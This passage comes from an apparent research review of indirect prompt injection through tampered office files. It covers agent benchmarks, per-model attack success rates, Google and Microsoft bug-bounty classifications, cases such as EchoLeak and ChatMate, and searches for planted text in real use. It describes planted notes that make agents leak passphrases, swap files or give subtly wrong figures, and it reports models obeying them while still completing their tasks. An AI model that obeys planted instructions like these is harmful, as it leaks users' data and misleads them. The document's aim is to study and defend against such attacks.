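### AgentDojo and AgentDyn

*AgentDojo* (2024) contains 97 tasks and 629 attack cases in simulated banking, travel, chat and office applications. In a typical task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a named file. The tasks are short, averaging 3.5 steps. An attack case plants an instruction in something the agent is expected to read, so the result depends mainly on whether the model follows that instruction.

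Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that such tasks are too simple. An agent can plan nearly all of them in advance from the user's request, and the files and web pages contain almost no honest instructions. A system that ignored every instruction it found there would therefore score well but be of little use in an office. The researchers wrote 60 longer tasks, averaging 7.1 steps, and in each one the agent comes across at least one helpful instruction from a third party. They combined these with 28 attacks to make 560 cases in shopping, software development and daily life.

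AgentDyn also restricts planted text to places where an outsider could plausibly write. In one AgentDojo case, the attack is in the main text of a website whose honest owner would not have put it there, while AgentDyn's version places it in an advertising banner.

Without defences, the AgentDyn attacks succeeded 38 per cent of the time on GPT-4o, 21 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12 per cent on Claude Sonnet 3.5. Li and colleagues featured these older models because developers had probably trained newer ones on the widely used attack wording. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are weak against the latest models. Researchers now use both benchmarks mainly to compare defences. Neither measures how likely an agent is to come across one tampered file among hundreds.

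### How APEX-Harm works

Yang and colleagues took their tasks from APEX-Agents, a benchmark written by investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. They chose five tasks from each profession. In one task, the agent works out how unspent investment money affects a company's cash position, and in another it finds the cancellation terms in a shipbuilding contract. Tasks come with an average of 175 files, and the Word and PDF files average 43 pages. The agent can also use simulated email, chat and calendar applications.

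In the category closest to document tampering, which the researchers call static prompt injection, the attacker adds one new file, message or calendar entry. A file's name contains a few keywords from the task, and its visible text reads like a working note. According to the note, the agent must complete an extra step, such as copying a passphrase into a shared folder, before it starts the analysis. The researchers paired each of the 15 tasks with two attacker goals, making 30 cases.

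A second category of 30 cases uses a background program that monitors the shared folder. After the agent reads a file, the program hides or renames it and substitutes one that leads to a planted instruction. The other four categories rely on getting the agent to run the attacker's program, which succeeded in 73 to 84 per cent of runs on average when the user had asked the agent to run it.

Dividing the attack success rate (ASR) by the exposure rate (ER) gives the share of exposed runs in which the attack succeeded:

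ASR / ER = successful attacks / exposed runs

A run counts as exposed if the requested action and its target appear in anything a tool returned to the agent, even if the agent then ignored them. The benchmark uses fixed rules to score most attacks, for example by checking the attacker's mailbox for the stolen file. Gemini 3.6 Flash, also one of the models tested, judged the cases that needed interpretation. It agreed with a human annotator on 38 of 40 decisions about exposure and on all 20 about success.

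### Exposure and success by model

The table gives results for the 30 static prompt injection cases on eight of the 12 models. The task score is the average share of an expert's marking criteria that the agent's work met.

| Model | Exposure rate | Attack success rate | ASR / ER | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0.82 |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.87 |
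| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 60% | 3% | 6% | 0.41 |
| **Opus 5** | 97% | 7% | 7% | 0.84 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 87% | 17% | 19% | 0.82 |
| **GPT-5.6 Terra** | 87% | 27% | 31% | 0.77 |
| **Kimi K3** | 90% | 43% | 48% | 0.78 |
| **GLM 5.3 Flash** | 97% | 67% | 69% | 0.85 |
| *Average of all 12* | 89% | 23% | 26% | 0.78 |

GLM 5.3 Flash read the planted text in 29 of its 30 runs and followed it in 20 of those 29 (69 per cent). Opus 5 also read the text in 29 runs but followed it in only two. The two models found the attacker's file equally often, so they differed only in what they did after reading it. In workspaces of this size, the agents seldom overlooked a new file with a relevant name.

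The attacks' low success rate against GPT-5.6 Luna is limited evidence that it resists manipulation, because it read the planted text in only 18 runs. Its poor task score suggests that it may have explored the files less thoroughly than the other models. When the background program swapped files, Luna read the planted text in four of 30 runs and followed it in all four.

Across all 12 models, the file-swapping attack succeeded in 17 per cent of runs, compared with 23 per cent for attacks using static files and messages. It did worse because the models read the attack text in only 62 per cent of runs. Once they had read it, they were about as likely to obey it, doing so 28 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for static files and messages.

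Thirty cases are too few to rank the best models. GPT-6 Astra followed none of the 24 instructions it read, but if the runs were independent, a model that obeyed 12 per cent of the time would produce that result in about one test in 20. Under the same assumption, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate is about 2 to 21 per cent for Opus 5 and 49 to 81 per cent for GLM 5.3 Flash. The gap between those two is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

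Yang and colleagues also ran the models at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before acting. They set GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Luna to low and the others to high or maximum. A different setting could change both how many files an agent reads and how it responds to them.

### A new file compared with an edited one

Yang and colleagues compared planting a new file with editing an existing one in 20 cases on two models. Editing was much less effective, even though the attacker knew the full request and chose a file that the agent had read in an earlier run. The researchers inserted the attacker's instruction either at the top of the file or beside a section that matched the task's keywords.

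| Position of the planted text | GPT-5.6 Terra: exposure | GPT-5.6 Terra: success | Gemini 3.6 Flash: exposure | Gemini 3.6 Flash: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New file with a task-related name** | 85% | 50% | 95% | 75% |
| **Existing file, at the top** | 20% | 0% | 20% | 10% |
| **Existing file, near a matching section** | 45% | 0% | 60% | 10% |

Much of the difference comes from whether the agent sees the planted text. An agent that opens a short new note will probably read all of it, but it may extract only one table or clause from a long contract. In the main test, 88 per cent of Gemini 3.8 Flash's direct tool calls ran code, often to search files or inspect spreadsheets, and such code can return only a few lines. This would also explain why planted text worked better near a relevant section than at the top.

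Exposure cannot fully explain the difference. GPT-5.6 Terra obeyed the planted text in 10 of the 17 runs in which it read a new file. At that rate, it would have obeyed about five of the nine times it read text placed near a matching section, but it never did. Perhaps an odd request stands out in a genuine contract, whereas an attacker can write a whole new file to make the request seem natural. The researchers did not test this, and their 20 cases mix plain planted instructions with instructions to run a program. Placement may affect the two types differently.

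The result applies to agents that choose what to read, not to an assistant summarising a file that the user has open. The comparison also covers only instructions. If Eve changed a figure in Alice's report, an agent asked for that figure would look up the altered line and find no strange request to reject.

An attacker who adds a file may not need to know much about the victim's task. In another test of 20 cases, the researchers replaced the keywords with generic names and wording. Exposure fell from 85 to 70 per cent on GPT-5.6 Terra and from 95 to 80 per cent on Gemini 3.6 Flash, but stayed at 95 per cent or higher on the other two models. The attack success rate fell by 5 to 15 percentage points on three models and rose by 5 on the fourth. An agent that explores the folder widely might therefore still find a generic file, though this would be less likely on a company drive with tens of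 thousands of files.

### Spreadsheets, documents and messages

The researchers compared file types on one model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, with five cases for each type.

| Type | Exposed runs | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Excel spreadsheet** | 3 of 5 | 2 |
| **PDF** | 4 of 5 | 2 |
| **Plain text** | 4 of 5 | 2 |
| **Word document** | 5 of 5 | 2 |
| **Web page (HTML)** | 3 of 5 | 1 |
| **Markdown** | 5 of 5 | 1 |
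| **Calendar entry** | 5 of 5 | 3 |
| **Email** | 5 of 5 | 3 |
| **Chat message** | 5 of 5 | 4 |

Among the files, spreadsheets have the highest success rate, at 67 per cent, but this is two successes in three exposures. One different outcome would change the order, so these figures do not establish that an Excel file is more dangerous than a Word file. Attacks through messages and calendar entries succeeded in 10 of 15 exposed runs, and attacks through files in 10 of 24. The difference may be real, since requests are normal in messages, but the numbers are small enough for chance to explain it.

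Yang and colleagues list PowerPoint files among those their attacker could use but did not test any. The benchmark therefore does not cover attacks like the one in 2024 in which Martin and Yeung used speaker notes to change Gemini's summary. The comparison also does not separate out comments or white text, which affect whether a human colleague would notice the attack.

### Disclosure to colleagues and to outsiders

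Some of the planted instructions told the agent to send information out of the company, for instance by emailing a file to the attacker. Others told it to put information where an unauthorised colleague could see it, such as a shared folder or a calendar entry. The researchers broke down the results by destination for three models, with 14 external and 16 internal cases per model in each category.

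| Model | New file or message: external | New file or message: internal | Swapped files: external | Swapped files: internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek V4 Flash** | 7% | 94% | 0% | 88% |
| **GLM 5.3 Flash** | 64% | 100% | 29% | 94% |
| **GPT-5.6 Terra** | 21% | 75% | 0% | 44% |

The internal attacks did better in all six comparisons. When a planted note instructed DeepSeek V4 Flash to email the user's request to an outside address, the model described this as a data leak in its recorded reasoning and refused. When another note instructed it to save a client's code in the shared folder, the model described the step as a harmless file operation and complied. GLM 5.3 Flash likewise treated a calendar entry containing details of the user's task as ordinary scheduling.

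This favours insiders, because an employee such as Eve can collect the information from a folder she is already allowed to open. A rule that blocks email to unknown recipients would not stop her.

The two groups differed in more than destination. Most of the external cases involved email, chat messages or web links, while most of the internal ones involved saving a file. Some of the information, such as the client's country, was also less sensitive. A stricter test would send the same information by the same method to an authorised colleague, an unauthorised colleague and an outsider.

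The breakdown also doesn't match the main results. For GLM 5.3 Flash, it shows 25 successes in the 30 static prompt injection cases, or 83 per cent, whereas the main table shows 67 per cent. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the breakdown shows 53 per cent and the main table 27 per cent. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. If the breakdown comes from a separate set of runs, success rates vary considerably between sets. The gap between internal and external disclosure is large enough that its direction probably holds, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

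### Correct work during a successful attack

GLM 5.3 Flash had one of the highest task scores in the static prompt injection cases, 0.85, and also the highest attack success rate. In one run, it was analysing the reliability of an electricity network when it read a planted note about archive access. It wrote the project's passphrase to a shared folder, then completed the analysis and received full marks, so a manager who reviewed only the analysis would have found nothing wrong.

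The planted notes encourage this outcome because they contain instructions to take one extra step and then continue with the original task. A secret attack like this works best if the user receives good work and has no reason to check the record of the agent's actions.

An attack on the answer itself, by contrast, would lower the task score. If a planted instruction made the agent report the wrong cash position, an expert marking the work would compare it with the correct figure and deduct points. The user could not make that comparison, because they asked the agent for a figure they did not already have.

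### Limits of APEX-Harm

The researchers ran each case once per model, so they did not measure how much results vary between runs. They built the workspaces for testing and added secrets for the agent to leak. They ran the models in a research system that lacks whatever filters and permissions Google and Microsoft add to their own assistants. The 15 tasks cover only finance, law and consulting, and none is an everyday request such as summarizing last week's meeting notes.

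The attacker also wrote each static attack in advance and, unlike Måløy in the Word test, did not improve it after a failure. A score of zero against fixed wording is therefore weak evidence that an agent would resist an attacker who keeps revising. Yang and colleagues similarly note that Sonnet 5 scored 0 per cent in several categories despite often reading the planted text, so the results cannot show how it would cope with stronger attacks.

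For document tampering, though, the choice of goals matters most. APEX-Harm has 24 goals, and nearly all of them are to disclose information, pass on links or run programs. The one that comes closest to interfering with the user's answer is to save a copy of it in a shared folder. None is to change a figure, leave out a source or alter a conclusion, so a model could score perfectly on the benchmark and still repeat a false total from a tampered report.

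### Benchmarks that score a wrong answer

*The Devil is in the Context* compares two possible attacks on a user who asks for a summary of an invoice. In one, the attacker plants an instruction to replace the summary with an unrelated advertisement. In the other, the planted instruction is to report a lower total than the invoice shows. The user would see that the advertisement is not a summary, but could miss the false total because the rest of the answer looks right.

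Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *On Task, Off Track*. They took existing tasks, such as answering questions from a document or summarising it, and had a language model propose answers that were close to the correct one but contained an error. In their leading example, planning notes give a workshop's start time as 10 a.m., and a planted instruction asks for an announcement that says 11 a.m. For comparison, they planted instructions from earlier benchmarks that asked for unrelated output, such as an advertisement or a false request to log in.

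The table shows how often a single attempt succeeded. The last column covers AgentDojo tasks in which the attack tried to make the agent carry out its next step incorrectly, for example by scheduling a payment for the wrong day.

| Model | Unrelated output | Wrong answer, all document tasks | Wrong answer, one summarisation set | Wrong step in AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3.7 Flash** | 0.1% | 3.7% | 6.5% | 5.4% |
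| **Claude Opus 5** | 0.8% | 7.6% | 6.8% | 3.4% |
| **GLM-5.3** | 0.3% | 15.2% | 15.0% | 13.1% |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 0.1% | 15.9% | 23.8% | 13.7% |
| **Kimi K3** | 0.4% | 16.4% | 17.8% | 6.2% |
| **Meta-SecAlign-70B** | 1.1% | 17.8% | 28.0% | 9.6% |
| **DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash** | 6.0% | 27.1% | 25.3% | 16.4% |

Every model was more likely to follow an instruction to give a slightly wrong answer than an instruction to produce something unrelated. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never produced the advertisement or the log-in request, but it followed about one in six of the instructions to answer wrongly. Even Meta-SecAlign-70B, which its developers trained to resist prompt injection, gave the attacker's wrong answer in about 18 per cent of attempts. A test with only unrelated requests would have made these models look almost immune.

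Gong and colleagues suspect that models reject requests to abandon the user's task but accept changes that seem relevant to it. Their results fit that explanation but don't prove it, because the two sets of instructions also differ in wording and in the size of the requested changes.

The rates are for simple attacks. Each was one plain instruction, placed at a random point in the document and not adapted to any model. A system message also warned most of the models that the document was untrusted. But the attacks probably succeeded more often because the model that wrote them could see the user's request and a correct answer, which a real attacker might have to guess, and because the models under test ran with little or no reasoning.

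The scoring excluded any error that a model also made without the attack. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, classified each attack on a document task as successful or unsuccessful. For wrong-answer attacks, its classifications matched those of three human experts 92 per cent of the time. The experts also checked a sample of the answers that attacks on document tasks were meant to produce, and confirmed that 91 per cent were wrong.

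Resistance to one kind of attack did not predict resistance to the other. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate of wrong answers in the document tasks, but it followed planted instructions in 37 per cent of the static prompt injection runs in APEX-Harm. GPT-5.6 Sol's rates were similar, at 16 and 17 per cent. The numbers are not directly comparable because the settings and tasks differed. Still, a company choosing an assistant to summarise reports would learn little from a disclosure score alone.

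False claims can also change an agent's decision without an explicit command. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) presents 90 cases in which someone with a legitimate role plants text to influence a decision that is not theirs to make. In one, a buyer is owed a refund of $899.99 according to the shop's records but submits evidence claiming $1,074.99. Some versions of the evidence contain an instruction to pay that sum, while others cite an invented policy or state a higher authorised total. In 28 of the cases, the agent is a company's internal assistant, and the attacker is a supplier, partner or client who shares a workspace with the company.

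The attacks succeeded in 17 per cent of runs on average across five models, all older than those in APEX-Harm. Invented rules, false claims about which options were available, and false statements of fact each worked better than telling the agent what to do. This is consistent with the success of CorruptRAG, which also relied on claims instead of commands.

The benchmark still leaves out a case like Eve's. The Amazon team counts something as an attack only if the user's request settles the disputed point or names the record or procedure that settles it. If the sales director asks for a summary of the sales reports without saying which one to trust, Eve's figures come from one of the sources the director asked about. The researchers class a false statement by an authorised source as misinformation, which usually takes independent evidence to detect.

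Two narrower benchmarks also check the result, not only whether the AI obeyed a command. *ResumeShield* (2026) tests AI systems that screen job applications. An attack can succeed by raising a candidate's score more than a set margin above the score for the same CV without the planted text. In *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), a software tool gives a data-analysis agent a plausible false value while the source tables stay correct, and the researchers compare the agent's answer with the true one. The agent could in principle find the mistake by checking the tables, but that would not help if someone had altered the tables themselves.

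None of these benchmarks combines a search through hundreds of shared files with an attack on the answer. *LivePI* (2026) includes a tampered to-do list of the kind an attacker could leave in a shared folder, but the user's request directs the agent to it. Multiplying GPT-5.6 Sol's 87 per cent exposure rate in APEX-Harm by its 23.8 per cent rate of wrong answers in the summarisation set gives a combined rate of about 21 per cent. That is only a rough guess, because it assumes that a model responds to a planted instruction it finds among 175 files in the same way as to one in a single document it is given.

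## Vendor decisions, vulnerability records and signs of real use

Google and Microsoft have both had to decide whether a tampered document that changes an assistant's output is a security flaw. When Martin and Yeung reported the false password warning in Gmail, Google marked the report "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)" and did not track it as a security issue. It classified the speaker-notes attack in Slides the same way, adding that it already knew of the problem. The status presumably means that Gemini was working as designed, since Google is very unlikely to have wanted it to send users to a fake password page.

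Microsoft confirmed the behaviour behind Måløy's attack on Word and tried twice to block it. But when Måløy published, The Hacker News found no separate Microsoft advisory and no number for the attack in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue of security flaws. It searched the CVE site, the US National Vulnerability Database and Microsoft's Security Update Guide.

### Where the rules draw the line

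Microsoft (2023) announced a severity classification for AI flaws in August 2023. Attacks through tampered documents fall under its category of inference manipulation, in which an attacker changes the model's response to a request without changing the model. In Microsoft's table, as it stood in late 2024, the rating of a prompt injection depends on what the attacker gains. A flaw that lets the attacker steal another user's data or perform privileged actions as that user is Critical if it requires no action from the victim and Important if it requires one, such as clicking a link. If the attacker can only influence the output, Microsoft calls it a content-related issue, gives it no severity rating and assesses it separately under its responsible AI principles.

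Microsoft treats the same result as more serious when it comes from poisoned training data. It rates model poisoning Critical if the model generates content that other users see. A false sales figure could therefore be a critical flaw if the attacker had corrupted the training data, but a content-related issue if the attacker had written it in a shared file. One possible reason is that a poisoned model can mislead all its users.

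Google set its criteria through its bug bounties, which pay outsiders who report flaws. Google (2023) published the first list of criteria for AI products in October 2023. The same wording appears in Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, the terms of a program that paid between $100 and $13,337 per report. These criteria applied when Martin and Yeung reported their findings in 2024.

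Under its rules, Google accepted reports of prompt injections that the victim cannot see and that change the victim's account or assets. It also accepted reports of injections into tools whose output feeds "decisions that directly affect victim users". It excluded false or misleading content that users generate in their own sessions.

A false summary in Google Drive does not fit neatly under any of these criteria. It changes no file or account setting. It appears in the victim's own session, but that exclusion seems to be aimed at people who trick a chatbot themselves, and here someone else wrote the instructions. The rule about decisions fits best, if it covers decisions people make after reading an answer. A manager who turns down a good contract because of a false summary, for example, harms their own company. If Google meant only decisions that software makes automatically, the summary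 falls outside the rule. Martin and Yeung do not report which criterion Google applied.

Google was more consistent than Microsoft about training data. It accepted reports of poisoned training data only when the model's output changed a victim's account or data, so an altered answer alone did not qualify there either.

In October 2025 Google moved AI reports into a new AI Vulnerability Reward Program. The program excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules) and alignment issues, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google said a reward scheme was not the right format for content-related issues and asked people to report them through the feedback functions in its products.

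Taken literally, this would exclude every attack that uses planted instructions. But the German news site heise online reports that Google's list of qualifying flaws includes hidden prompt injections that change the victim's account. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) also describes the scheme as rewarding researchers who discover new attacks of this type. Most likely, Google does not pay for prompt injection itself but does pay for some of the things an attacker can achieve with it.

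The top category in Google's AI bug bounty covers attacks that modify a victim's account or data "with a clear security impact", as quoted in TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* lists Gmail, Drive and Calendar among the products with the highest rewards, and says bonuses can raise a payment to $30,000.

The table sets the two companies' rules side by side, using Microsoft's criteria from late 2024 and Google's from October 2025.

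| Effect of the attack | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|
| **Steals the victim's data, with no action by the victim** | Critical | In scope, up to $15,000 before bonuses |
| **Steals the victim's data after a click** | Important | In scope, if the user did not approve the disclosure |
| **Changes the victim's account or data** | Critical or Important, if it counts as a privileged action | In scope, up to $20,000 before bonuses |
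| **Manipulates the victim's assistant persistently** | No separate entry | In scope |
| **Changes one answer** | Content-related issue, no severity rating | Content-related issue, out of scope |

Under these criteria, Google could classify some attacks differently even though they have the same effect on the reader. If planted text made Gemini halve the figures in a saved document, Google might count that as a change to the victim's data, but it probably would not if Gemini halved them only in a summary beside the document. A false statement that Gemini stored in its memory and repeated for weeks might qualify as persistent manipulation, but the same statement in a single answer would not, even if a director closed a regional office because of it.

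The Word attack is hard to classify under Microsoft's criteria. Copilot wrote altered figures into a file, but the user had asked it to write that file, so Microsoft may not regard this as a privileged action. Copilot also copied the planted instructions into the report, which is harder to describe as a content problem because it gives the attacker a way to affect later drafts. Microsoft's table has no entry for text that spreads between files.

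### The argument for treating it as a content problem

Google's 2024 post *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives three reasons for leaving jailbreaks out of its bug bounty program. They usually affect only the user's own session, which makes the harm difficult to judge. It is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, which matters because Google rewards only the first person to report a flaw. Any model may also have infinitely many jailbreaks, so a complete fix may be impossible.

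The first reason does not apply to a tampered document, which affects someone else's session, but the other two do. Måløy rewrote his instructions on the day he found that Microsoft had blocked the original ones, so a company that paid for each new wording could have to keep paying for a long time.

Google also had trouble reproducing reports. The same model can respond differently to the same prompt, and a small change to the model can make a problem disappear and later return. Google's staff could not tell whether they were making a mistake, the report was wrong, or the behaviour occurred about once in a hundred attempts. They would need about 300 independent attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing an attack that rare at least once. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) says that AI flaws in general often involve systems that behave probabilistically,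 which complicates classifying, reporting and fixing them.

Despite these difficulties, AI reports to Google led to changes about as often as reports to its wider bug-bounty programme. Google received over 140 AI reports in the first year, and about one in six led a product team to change something.

Vendors also have the more basic argument that the assistant did its job. It repeated the contents of a report without showing anyone a file they had no right to see. If the report was wrong, its author is at fault, and the company can discipline the author or delete the file. A vendor that treated every false summary as a security flaw would have to investigate ordinary mistakes, such as typing errors in spreadsheets, and would have less time for flaws that let strangers read a company's mail.

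This argument works well for false content. Eve's first forged report contained only false figures, which Copilot presented alongside Alice's, and it is hard to say what Microsoft should have fixed.

The argument is weaker for the Google Drive test, where the "Chopin" document changed Gemini's summary of a document about bananas, so Gemini did not report what the banana document contained. The argument also does not cover the Word test, where Copilot halved figures that were correct in its sources.

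Nobody in these tests gained access to a forbidden file. But permissions also limit who can change a document, and attacking the summary gets around that limit. A vendor could answer that users can open the original with one click, but that only helps users who have a reason to open it.

When a user asks about one named file, a tester can tell the two situations apart by removing every other document and asking again. If the summary of the banana document changes when the Chopin document is removed, something other than the banana document was controlling it. The test is less useful for a broad question such as "How were sales last quarter?", because any relevant report ought to affect the answer. Even then, adding Eve's report should add her figures without removing Alice's, which disappeared once Eve told Copilot to disregard other sources.

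Google may still study an attack after marking a report of it "won't fix". According to Gavish, the company collects new attacks from blogs, social media, the press and its own testers. Staff reproduce each one, check whether it duplicates an earlier one, sort it by technique and impact, and assign it to a team. A report's status is therefore weak evidence of whether Google later changed Gemini in response. The catalogue that would show this is internal, so customers can't check which attacks it contains or which still work.

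### Cases that vendors handled as security flaws

Vendors responded differently to attacks that leaked data. EchoLeak, which Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, began with an email from outside the organisation. When an employee later asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email, Copilot could send confidential information from the employee's files and messages to the attacker's server (Reddy and Gujral, *EchoLeak*, 2025). The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May.

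Microsoft assigned EchoLeak the number CVE-2025-32711 and published an advisory on 11 June. A Microsoft spokesperson told Fortune that the company had dealt with the problem before it affected any customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind, meaning that it worked on a product in everyday use. They found no report that criminals had used it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none" on 14 June, in an assessment reproduced by the public vulnerability database GCVE (2025). That was three days after the flaw became public, so the assessment reflects only what was known then.

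INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10, in its entry *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, according to Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). The lower score counts a serious loss of confidentiality but no loss of integrity (keeping information complete and unaltered).

The scoring system, CVSS, gives confidentiality and integrity equal weight. A flaw that was just as easy to exploit but altered information instead of leaking it would also score 7.5, so CVSS can rate the severity of falsified information. The original dispute remains over whether a false summary counts as falsified information, since the stored report still contains the right figures.

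The second case is a flaw that Miggo Security found in how Gemini handled Google Calendar, which The Hacker News reported in January 2026. The attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation with instructions planted in its description. When the victim asked Gemini an ordinary question about the day's meetings, Gemini created a new event and wrote a summary of the victim's private meetings in it. Under many companies' calendar settings, the attacker could read that event. Google has since fixed the flaw.

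In this attack, Gemini gave the victim a harmless answer but did damage in the background. In the Slides test, it took no action, and the harm came from the answer itself. Both attacks used text that someone else had written and shared with the victim, but Google fixed one as a security flaw and classified the other as intended behaviour.

*Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026), published in August by the data-security company Rubrik, describes the third case, ChatMate. After a user asked Copilot about a malicious document, the attacker gained a live connection to that user's Copilot. The attacker could then type prompts, read the full answers and decide what to ask next, with access to the victim's Microsoft 365 data. The public catalogue lists the flaw as CVE-2026-32193, with a severity of 8.8.

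| Case | Entry point | Effect | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini in Slides, 2024** | Presentation | Replaces the summary | "Intended behaviour" |
| **EchoLeak, 2025** | Email | Sends internal data to the attacker | Fixed in May 2025, CVE with a severity of 9.3 |
| **Gemini and Calendar, 2026** | Calendar invitation | Reveals private meetings and creates events | Fixed |
| **Copilot in Word, 2026** | Document | Halves figures and copies the instructions | Two attempted fixes, no public CVE found |
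| **ChatMate, 2026** | Document | Gives the attacker live use of the victim's Copilot | CVE with a severity of 8.8 |

The differences in treatment are better explained by an attack's effect than by its entry point. All three attacks in which the attacker obtained data led to a fix or a CVE. Documents were the entry point in some cases with a CVE and some without, so the entry point does not explain the differences.

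Microsoft has recorded a vulnerability in Word's Copilot even though Copilot runs on Microsoft's own servers. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) describes the flaw, which allowed an attacker to disclose information and has a severity of 9.3. This is consistent with Microsoft having classified Måløy's attack as a content-related issue, but timing could also explain why that attack has no entry. Microsoft published the EchoLeak entry about a month after fixing the flaw, and the Word attack still worked in modified form when Måløy described it, so an entry might follow a complete fix.

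Customers can learn from a CVE that a problem existed and roughly when, and check their records for that period, even when Microsoft fixes the service on its own servers and they have nothing to install. This is arguably more useful for altered figures than for leaks, because fixing Copilot does not correct the reports it has already altered, and without a notice few people would have a reason to look for them.

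The classification also skews counts of CVEs. Microsoft itself assigned EchoLeak's CVE number, and under its criteria an attack that only changes an answer receives no severity rating. A count of Copilot's CVEs would therefore show many leaks and few altered answers, even if altered answers were more common.

### Searches for planted text in real use

In 2026, security teams at both companies looked for real attacks, mostly on the web and in email. In a study published in April, Google researchers searched Common Crawl, an archive that captures two to three billion public web pages a month, for phrases typical of prompt injection. Most of the initial matches were articles and research papers about prompt injection, so the researchers used Gemini to judge whether each suspicious passage belonged to the page's subject or seemed out of place. People then reviewed the results.

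Much of what remained was harmless or commercial. Some authors hid jokes that told an AI assistant to change its tone. Others wanted summaries of their pages to include extra context, or tried to keep AI systems away. Others told assistants to recommend their business over competitors, some using text apparently generated by marketing software. The researchers found only a few attempts to steal data. They also found some commands to delete a reader's files, but thought the one they showed as an example was unlikely to work.

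Several of these groups wanted to change what an assistant tells its user, as would someone who tampers with a sales report. Google considered the requests for extra context benign but noted that the same method could add misinformation. Someone could also put a similar line in an office file for an honest reason, such as to make sure any summary mentions that the figures are provisional.

Malicious cases rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. The researchers took this as a sign of growing interest, though they did not say how many cases they found. They described the attacks as unsophisticated and saw little sign that anyone was using the advanced methods security researchers had published in 2025. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that in the same week the security company Forcepoint published its own evidence of instructions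 planted on web pages.

Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and identified 50 different prompts from 31 companies that tried to influence an assistant's memory. Many were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, which requested a summary and also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Some prompts also tried to store entire passages of advertising.

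All the companies were real businesses, in fields including health, finance and legal services, and one sold security products. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that provided ready-made buttons and were marketed as improving a site's "presence in AI memory". A marketing department could use them without knowing anything about prompt injection.

These prompts arrived through links and entered the assistant as if the user had typed them. One asked the assistant to read a security vendor's PDF and remember the vendor as an authority, but the instruction was in the link, not the PDF. Microsoft lists documents as another way to plant such instructions but does not report seeing anyone use them this way. It also says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several earlier reports. Its article's example of a finance chief who signs a large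 contract on an assistant's biased advice is hypothetical.

Still, the campaign shows that ordinary companies were willing to manipulate an assistant's recommendations when the method was cheap and looked like marketing. A supplier who sends a proposal to a customer has much the same incentive, and the customer may well save that proposal in a shared folder.

The closest examples involving documents come from research publishing. In 2025, some manuscripts turned out to contain hidden instructions to AI systems that might review them. The authors were trying to influence the reviews, as job applicants do when they hide instructions in a CV. The hidden text shows what the authors intended, but not that a reviewer used an AI system or that the instructions changed a review. The authors had also written the manuscripts themselves and submitted them openly, so nobody had tampered with another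 person's report or put a forged file in a company's folder.

None of these reports describes a confirmed case in which someone used a shared office file to change an assistant's answer outside a test.

### Why an attack might leave no public record

The searches did not cover the places where such a case would appear. Common Crawl skips pages that require a login, so it excludes every private folder in Drive or SharePoint. Microsoft's study covered links in email. To find a tampered budget, someone would have to search a company's own files or examine what its assistant had read, and the results would normally stay inside the company.

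Victims may also fail to recognise an attack. A wrong figure in a summary looks like an ordinary assistant mistake, and a user who notices it will probably just correct it, whereas somebody is likely to investigate missing money or confidential files published online. Help Net Security's *Microsoft details AI prompt abuse techniques targeting AI assistants* quotes Microsoft's warning that manipulation through language can leave "little or no obvious trace", and that some attempts go unnoticed without proper logging.

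Even when a user suspects an attack, there may be no public record of it. Google directs reports about content to the feedback functions in its products and keeps its catalogue of attacks internal. A company that discovers an employee's forgery might treat it as a disciplinary matter and not want to publicise that its managers relied on false figures.

Invented numbers show how much difference this could make. If victims noticed 5 per cent of attacks and one in ten of those became public, each attack would have a 0.5 per cent chance of becoming public. If the attacks were independent, the chance that none of *n* attacks became public would be 0.995ⁿ. For 100 attacks that is about 61 per cent, so a lack of public cases would be unsurprising. For 1,000 attacks it is less than 1 per cent, so a lack of public cases would be good evidence that nothing on that scale had happened. But this conclusion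 depends heavily on the detection rate, which nobody has measured. If victims noticed only one attack in 200, there would be about a 61 per cent chance that none of 1,000 attacks became public.

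## Defences and the tests they have faced

Most defences against tampered documents aim to stop the model from following planted instructions. Their developers usually test them by counting how often an attacker gets an assistant to leak data or take an unauthorised action, and few of the tests check whether the attacker altered the assistant's answers. Most of these defences have nothing to detect in a file that contains false figures but no instructions.

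### Marking file text as untrusted

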